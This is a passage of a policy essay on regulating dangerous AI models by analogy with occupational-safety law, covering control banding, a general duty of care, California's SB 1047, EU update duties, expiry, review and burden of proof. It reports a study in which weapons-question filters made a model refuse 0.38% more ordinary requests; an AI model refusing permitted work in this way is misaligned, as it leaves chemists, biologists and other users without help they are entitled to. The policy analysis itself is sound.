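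|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested for it | No release, limited use inside the company | A first round of tests |
| Tests were too few or too weak to rule it out | Access for vetted users, strong protection against theft | More attempts, better tests, a second team |
| Thorough tests found the model well short of it | Ordinary release with monitoring | A material change to the model |
| Repeated tests confirmed it | Release only if outside testers fail to defeat the safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards fail |

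This is control banding rather than exposure banding, because exposure to AI has no good equivalent of dose. An inspector can measure how much dust a mason breathes, and halving the dust reduces his risk. Exposure to AI could be measured by the number of people who use a model, the number of questions they ask or the computing power they consume, but none of these tracks the danger well. Millions of people can ask a chatbot for recipes without harming anyone, while one person might need only a few answers to get past the hardest step in making a pathogen. The people at risk may never have used the model. An employer can also ventilate a workshop after discovering a hazard, but a developer that has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

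Counting attempts works for some narrow questions, such as how many tries a break-in takes, but it would be a mistake to base a general limit on it.

The risk from a model can also change after its tests. More training, new tools or more computing time per question can make the model more capable, and wider access changes the risk even if the model stays the same. The EU's code of practice deals with this fairly well. Companies that sign it must update their report to the AI Office when a change or an incident undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. At the pace AISI measured in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.3 in six months, so the duty to update after a material change is the more important of the two.

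### A general duty for developers

California came close to imposing a general duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing or enabling mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a law that instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

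The main proposals of 2026, such as the National Security Agency bill in Congress and the Commons business committee's regulator, rely on checks before release. Such checks can stop a danger that examiners think to look for. A general duty would also cover the ones they miss, but copying OSHA's clause would bring its weaknesses along:

- *Recognition.* Developers that publish lists of dangers have recognised them, so the duty would fall most heavily on the most open companies. A statute should also cover dangers that a careful developer would have found by testing.
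- *Likelihood.* An AI-assisted pandemic may be unlikely in any given year and still be worth preventing. The law should weigh the probability of a harm together with its size.
- *Feasibility.* Given AISI's doubts about today's safety techniques, a developer could argue that no effective remedy exists, unless the law counts restricting or postponing the release as one.

Even with these changes, a general duty is enforced mainly after an incident, when a court decides whether the developer took enough care. It gives companies a reason to be careful and helps engineers and insurers argue for caution within them. But it provides no way to determine at launch whether a particular model is safe enough, so it can supplement thresholds but not replace them.

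### The costs of acting early and of waiting

Early rules can use the wrong measure. Senate Bill 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He had a point, because the amount of computing used to train a model, much like the weight of titanium dioxide, is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Developers have since made models more capable by letting them reason for longer after training, which a training threshold does not count.

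Regulators had the same trouble with nanomaterials. Most countries settled on a range of 1 to 100 nanometres, but Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025) point out in *25 years of research and regulation* that larger particles may also pose risks. Whether a powder counts as a nanomaterial can also depend on which diameter of its irregular particles the laboratory measures. Once adopted, a wrong measure can stay in use for a long time, as OSHA's limits from the early 1970s have.

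Precaution also burdens harmless work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that block questions about weapons. The filters made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised its computing costs by 23.7%. That is 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and they would probably affect chemists and biologists disproportionately. Anthropic could afford the extra computing more easily than a start-up or a university.

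The argument against waiting is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. Silicosis has no cure, and regulators cannot retrieve a released pathogen or a stolen AI model. Evidence strong enough to satisfy everyone may come only from people who have already been harmed.

Neither objection settles the matter in general, because the answer depends on the size of the harm and on what a delay would achieve. Suppose postponing a launch by six weeks costs the developer and its customers $1 billion, and a catastrophic attack would cost $100 billion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the attack by one percentage point:

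$1 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.01, or 1%

A six-week launch delay could conceivably reduce the danger if testers use the time to find and repair a serious weakness, but it mostly just postpones the danger if nobody does anything. A regulator that postpones a launch should therefore say which tests it is waiting for.

### Expiry, review and the burden of proof

An expiry date ends a rule unless someone renews it. This suits emergency orders, which officials issue in haste. OSHA's emergency standards, for example, last only six months. But expiry helps a rule's opponents, who only have to prevent a vote on renewal. The first federal safety standards for coal mines lapsed after a year, although mining was no safer. In autumn 2025, an American law protecting companies that shared information about cyber attacks lapsed for about six weeks during a budget dispute, despite wide support in both parties.

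With scheduled review, a rule stays in force while someone reconsiders it. California's 2025 law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definition of the models the law covers. Scheduled review is safer than expiry when the harm could be irreversible, but it can become a formality, and California's legislature may ignore the department's advice. A review therefore needs a deadline for the decision as well as the report.

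Shifting the burden of proof makes the developer show that a control is unnecessary. The EU's AI Act does this for models above its systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ calculations by letting the developer present evidence that its model is an exception. This partly corrects for a crude measure and makes the company that holds the data bear the consequences of uncertainty. However, nobody can prove that a model is harmless in every use, so the law has to specify which tests are enough. Large companies can also afford to produce more evidence, and the regulator needs experts who can tell when that evidence is selective.

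The three devices suit different rules. For the few models whose misuse could be catastrophic, the developer should bear the burden of proof, and controls should stay in place until the regulator has ruled on the developer's evidence. The regulator would need a deadline of weeks, with a right of appeal if it missed the deadline, because otherwise it could block a model by doing nothing. Precautions that mainly affect smaller developers and academic research should by default expire after a year or two, because the more likely mistake there is keeping a useless rule.
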